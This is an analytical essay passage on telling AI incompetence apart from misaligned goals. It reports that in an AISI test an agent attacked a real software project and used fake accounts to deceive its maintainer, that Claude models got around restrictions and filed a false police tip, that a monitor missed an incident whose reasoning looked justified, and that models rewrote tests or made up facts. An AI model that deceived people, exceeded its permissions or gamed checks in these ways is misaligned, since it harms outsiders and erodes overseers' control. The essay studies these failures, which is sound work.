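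The software failed to recognize what was in front of it, and nothing here suggests it had a wrong goal. The failure was deadly because the car was heavy and moving fast, so a few seconds of error were enough, and because nothing intervened. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and the human operator was looking at a phone. The Board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety procedures as a contributing one, so the software's incompetence was only part of the explanation.

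The car had lost very little of its skill, and it kept to its lane and held its speed almost to the end. If it had been weaving, the operator would probably have looked up. A policy that drives well except in an unusual situation is more dangerous than one that fails completely, because people let it drive. A policy that fails completely, like the agent that got stuck when researchers turned its view upside down, is easy to notice and switch off.

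### Small errors in long tasks

The chance of an error also grows with the number of steps. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps without an error.

Errors make long harmful plans less likely to succeed, but they also cause accidents. If an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong, a harmful plan that needs 100 correct steps in a row will fail about 63% of the time. An accident, however, needs only one bad step. If one in every hundred errors damages something, the agent will cause damage in about 1% of its 100-step tasks. Across a million such tasks a day, that is about 10,000 damaging accidents, even though each agent looks fairly reliable.

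Errors also give less protection against harmful plans if the agent can try again. With a 37% chance of success on each of five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.63⁵, or about 90%. An agent that notices and repairs nine out of ten errors has about the same chance on its first attempt. So high error-incoherence, where mistakes vary from one attempt to the next, does little to stop an agent with a wrong goal if it can keep trying after a failure.

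### A proxy that uses up everything else

The pessimistic argument assumes that pursuing a proxy skillfully can do a great deal of harm. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a theorem about when this happens.

They imagine a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The last two are hard to measure, so the system's objective includes only the first two.

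The model makes these assumptions:

- The person's utility, U, increases with every attribute.
- Resources are limited, so the world can't have unlimited amounts of everything.
- The robot's proxy increases with each attribute it includes and ignores the rest.
- The robot keeps improving the proxy until it reaches the highest possible score, or without end if there is no highest score.

The theorem adds two conditions. First, for any level of utility u, the possible states with utility of at least u must form a compact set, which means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Second, at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall low enough, and how low depends on u. When both conditions hold, the robot eventually pushes utility below u, however low u is.

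The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among all possible states worth at least u. From there, the robot can give up some of an attribute the proxy omits and use the freed resources to raise one it includes. The new state has a higher proxy score, so it must be worth less than u. A robot that keeps raising the proxy score therefore eventually reaches a state worth less than u.

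The loss can grow quickly. Suppose, for example, that the true value is ln x + ln y, with a fixed budget x + y = 2, and the robot pursues only x.

| x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | −1.7 |
| 1.999 | 0.001 | −6.2 |

The last gains in the proxy reduce the true value the most. Between the third and fourth rows, x rises by about 5% while the true value falls by about 4.5. If x could keep getting closer to 2, the true value would fall without limit.

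The example also shows why the conditions matter. If something prevented y from dropping below 0.1, the value would never fall below about −1.7. If the true value were x + y, moving resources from y to x would do no harm, because the total would stay at 2. The logarithms cause the harm because each further unit of x adds less value and each further unit taken from y removes more.

A bad proxy can also look good at first, so someone who judged the system by its early results could conclude that it worked. If the robot starts with x = 0.5 and y = 1.5, the true value is −0.3, and pursuing x raises it to 0 by the time x reaches 1. The value then falls, dropping below its starting level once x passes 1.5. In the recommendation example, utility also rises at first and then falls quickly.

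Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had in mind objectives that designers write down incompletely, whereas a policy learns a misgeneralized goal. Their proof doesn't depend on where the goal came from, so it applies to any learned goal that meets the same assumptions. Many don't, because the theorem requires a goal that the agent can keep pursuing further and enough power to pursue it to the limit. For example, a mouse that has learned to go to the corner of a maze can't pursue that goal any further once it arrives.

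Even a slightly wrong proxy can do harm. People often value something partly for itself and partly because it leads to something else, and a system that learns from their choices may confuse the two. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that, in one constructed example, even slight confusion can cause severe misalignment. The agent that collected useless keys confused means and ends in a similar way, but it did little harm.

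Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two ways to avoid the loss. One is to keep the robot from changing anything its proxy leaves out. If y stays at 1 while x rises from 0.5 to 1, the true value can only go up. But this is hard to do when nobody can list everything that matters.

The other is regular correction, in which people check the state of the world at fixed intervals, then give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. In the example, they would let the robot pursue x from 0.5 to 1 and then stop it. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources, doesn't change the world faster than people can respond, and doesn't interfere with the corrections. Without the assumption about waste, the only strategy guaranteed to avoid a loss is to switch the robot off immediately.

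### Why a mouse in the wrong corner harms no one

The maze agent shows competent pursuit of the wrong goal about as clearly as any experiment does, but it does no damage. It can't affect anything outside the maze, each episode ends after a limited number of steps, and the researchers can stop or retrain it whenever they like.

The theorem assumes the opposite on all three points. The robot can drain the things people care about, it never stops, and nobody changes its proxy. These assumptions suggest checking how much a real system with a wrong goal can affect, how long it keeps going, and whether anyone can correct it in time.

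The Tempe crash required reach and a lack of correction, but hardly any persistence. In this respect, incompetence can be worse than a wrong goal, because an accident may be over in a second, whereas pursuing a proxy often takes long enough that someone may notice. But if Bushnaq is right that capable agents repair their skills but not their goals, correction of a wrong goal must usually come from outside. That also depends on people understanding what the agent is doing, which proved difficult in 2026.

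### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI agents on a cybersecurity challenge in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave the agents access to the live internet and turned off some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs, out of 122, in which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs by Claude Mythos 5, according to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes the model.

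In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that this caused no real-world harm. The agent had access to the open internet and kept trying, using several kinds of deception. AISI's security team eventually noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

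AISI had configured the challenge incorrectly, leaving it with no apparent solution. Cyber Daily reported that AISI thought this had pushed the agents toward more creative and transgressive methods. AISI had not previously realized that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions not to manipulate people.

Mythos 5 found a target, made a plan with several steps and carried out much of it, so a lack of skill doesn't explain the attack. The cause could be a wrong goal, but it could also be a false belief. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", meaning characters that AISI had created for the exercise. If it really believed this, its goal may have been fine. Similarly, someone at a murder-mystery party who tackles a passer-by, thinking they are one of the actors, is mistaken about the facts and may not want to hurt anyone.

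False belief is therefore a third possible explanation, and the usual definitions don't handle it well. An agent with the intended goal and a false belief can behave exactly like an agent with a true belief and a wrong goal. The agents-and-devices test uses only behaviour, so it would detect a goal in both cases. But an agent with a false belief needs better information rather than a different goal.

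In August, AISI still couldn't say which explanation was right. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI's researchers were unsure to what extent the agent "believed it was in a fictional test scenario".

### Telling the model that its target was real

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident with different information. During long tasks, an agent's record of its work can become too long for the model to read at once, so the agent works from a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones and added up to 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test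 and that the agent was using the real internet.

The model then continued from the edited summary. Another AI system generated realistic responses to the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet. The researchers ran this 25 times with no clarifications, 25 times with two, and so on up to 16.

Mythos 5 still prepared or attempted an attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications in place. But when the researchers stopped the task and asked it directly, about four clarifications were enough for it to say, more often than not, that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test.

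If a false belief had been the whole cause, correcting it should have stopped the attacks, just as the party guest would let go of the passer-by on learning the truth. The replay is therefore strong evidence against an innocent mistake. It also matters for safety more generally, because it suggests that accurate information may not be enough to make an agent behave well.

An explicit order had much more effect. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. So Mythos 5 mostly obeyed a prohibition but ignored the facts that would have justified one. Its behavioural objective looks something like "solve the challenge by any route nobody has forbidden", whereas the intended goal was to solve it without harming outsiders. The two goals require the same behaviour whenever the permitted routes are enough, but they led to different behaviour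 in a challenge with no apparent solution.

The belief explanation hasn't been fully ruled out. Mythos 5 may have accepted that the maintainer was real when asked, but reasoned otherwise while working. The 25 runs with all 16 clarifications suggest this. The researchers asked about the maintainer after every turn, and Mythos 5 answered "simulated" increasingly often as the task went on, although the evidence didn't support that answer.

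Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a project file intended for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 34%, it argued that the exercise must be solvable, so the target must be part of the exercise. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.

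The researchers found no clearly invalid arguments for the opposite conclusion, that the maintainer was real. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions let them finish their tasks. One-sided errors could also come from assuming at the start that the target is simulated, which is reasonable because it's true in most such exercises, but that wouldn't explain why the false answers became more common during the task. A general lack of ability doesn't explain the errors either, because Mythos 5 made more of them than less capable Anthropic models did.

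If the researchers are right, the model's aim of finishing the task helped to produce the false belief, so the belief isn't really a separate explanation. Correcting one such belief would leave the aim in place to produce another. But the researchers say their evidence for this cause is indirect, because they lacked information about how Anthropic trained the model. They also relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives the models' behaviour.

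Anthropic found something similar when it assessed separate cybersecurity incidents. When it edited a record to make clear that the situation wasn't a simulation, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. Anthropic adds that the models in those incidents never strayed from the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide evidence. They weren't seeking power or trying to avoid human control, so their wrong goal was much narrower than the ones pessimists fear most.

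The invalid reasoning does make correction harder. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitoring system would probably have missed one of the company's own incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions appear justified. A monitor can therefore miss an incident even when the agent hides nothing, if the agent's excuse looks sincere.

### What stopped the other models

Mythos 5 wasn't the only model to behave this way. In the replay, six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs included any explicit reasoning about harm.

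The researchers then built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with a clear target and an opportunity to attack someone outside the exercise. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main obstacle given in its reasoning.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
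| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same perfect record, but seemingly for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. GPT-5.5 is therefore a good example of the optimists' case, in which a model's limitations keep it from doing harm. But this protection lasts only while there are barriers to a successful attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why Mythos 5 attacked more often than the less capable Opus 4.8, and why each newer OpenAI model in the table attacked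 more often than the one before it.

Anthropic's later models break the trend, since they attacked much less than Mythos 5. This could mean that Anthropic has fixed much of the problem, but those models also raised the possibility of an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs the model correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. These results all come from cybersecurity challenges, and the rates may differ in other kinds of work.

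### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, some on US government websites. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits in their own tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

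Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, says the model filled in a form there indicating that it might have information about a killing.

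The damage was small, partly because the tip was marked as spam. But a believable false tip could waste detectives' time or distress a victim's family. Anthropic also didn't notify the police until 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was more than eleven weeks after the model sent the tip.

All three explanations are possible here. The model had enough skill to complete the form, but it may have lacked the judgement to see that it shouldn't use a murder inquiry for a practice exercise. It may have believed that the page was a copy or that nobody would read the form. Or it may have pursued "complete the example task" without regard for anyone who might receive the form. The instructions made harm more likely, because they told the model to act on random pages from the real web.

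Replaying the case could help separate these explanations. If telling the model that detectives read every tip stopped it from submitting one, the cause was probably a false belief. If the model couldn't pick out the sensitive forms in a list even after a little training, it lacked a skill. If it could identify them, knew that real people would read them, and still submitted them, a wrong goal would be the best explanation. No such test of this case appears to be public.

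The cases in which Claude got around a restriction are easier to classify. Deliberately working around a restriction requires knowing about it and takes some skill, so these cases look more like the attack on the software project, in which the model put finishing the task ahead of limits its designers wanted it to respect. But it isn't always obvious which limits are prohibitions. An employee who finds another way to open a web page when the first one fails may be showing initiative. Anthropic left out many details to protect the organisations involved, so outsiders can't easily judge each case.

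### Whether made-up facts are a wrong goal

Language models are well known for inventing facts, sources and quotations. The essay *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* argues that this often results from a learned wrong goal. Training rewards a model for a guess that is right but not for admitting that it doesn't know, so the model learns to guess. People usually take the inventions as a sign of incompetence, and some find that reassuring.

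Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing is always better than answering "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead lost 1 point, the same guess would earn 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points on average, and the model would do better to guess only when its chance of being right was above 50%.

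The essay treats flattery the same way, since a model is able to disagree with people. A coding agent that rewrites the tests so its faulty program passes may also have learned to make tests pass instead of writing the program its user wanted.

Shah and colleagues' definition can be used to check such claims. If a better prompt or a little further training gets a model to say "I don't know" when it should, the model already had the ability, and it may have been making things up in pursuit of another goal. This is plausible for many made-up facts, but not all. A model that has learned a false date and repeats it may be trying to answer correctly. The two errors can look identical, so the only way to tell them apart is to change the scoring or the prompt and see whether the answers change.

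Even where the essay is right, the failure differs from the one in CoinRun. The coin agent learned the wrong goal although its rewards were all correct. If training rewards guessing, a model that guesses has learned what its rewards favoured, and the scoring is at fault. The essay also blurs its own distinction when it suggests that a coding agent may sincerely try to help but misunderstand what its user wants, which is closer to a lack of skill.

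How reassuring an AI system's mistakes are depends on whether it is incompetent or competently pursuing the wrong goal. In the essay's example, a military drone has shot a child. If the drone can't aim, it kills only by chance. But if every soldier in its training data wore a hat and no civilian did, it may have learned to shoot people in hats, and better aim would make it deadlier. Similarly, a model that has learned to sound right will become more convincing as it improves, without necessarily becoming more honest. The comparison is fair, but the drone that can't aim is still dangerous, because it can kill people by firing into a crowd.

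A reader of the essay objects that if any departure from ideal behaviour counts as misalignment, every software bug does too. The reader thinks the concept was useful because it identified a new kind of failure, in which a machine behaves as though it were hostile. Shah and colleagues' definition partly answers the objection, because an ordinary bug rarely makes a system's behaviour fit some other goal. But a system that makes up facts can meet the definition without any sign of hostility, and so can a mouse that walks to the wrong corner.
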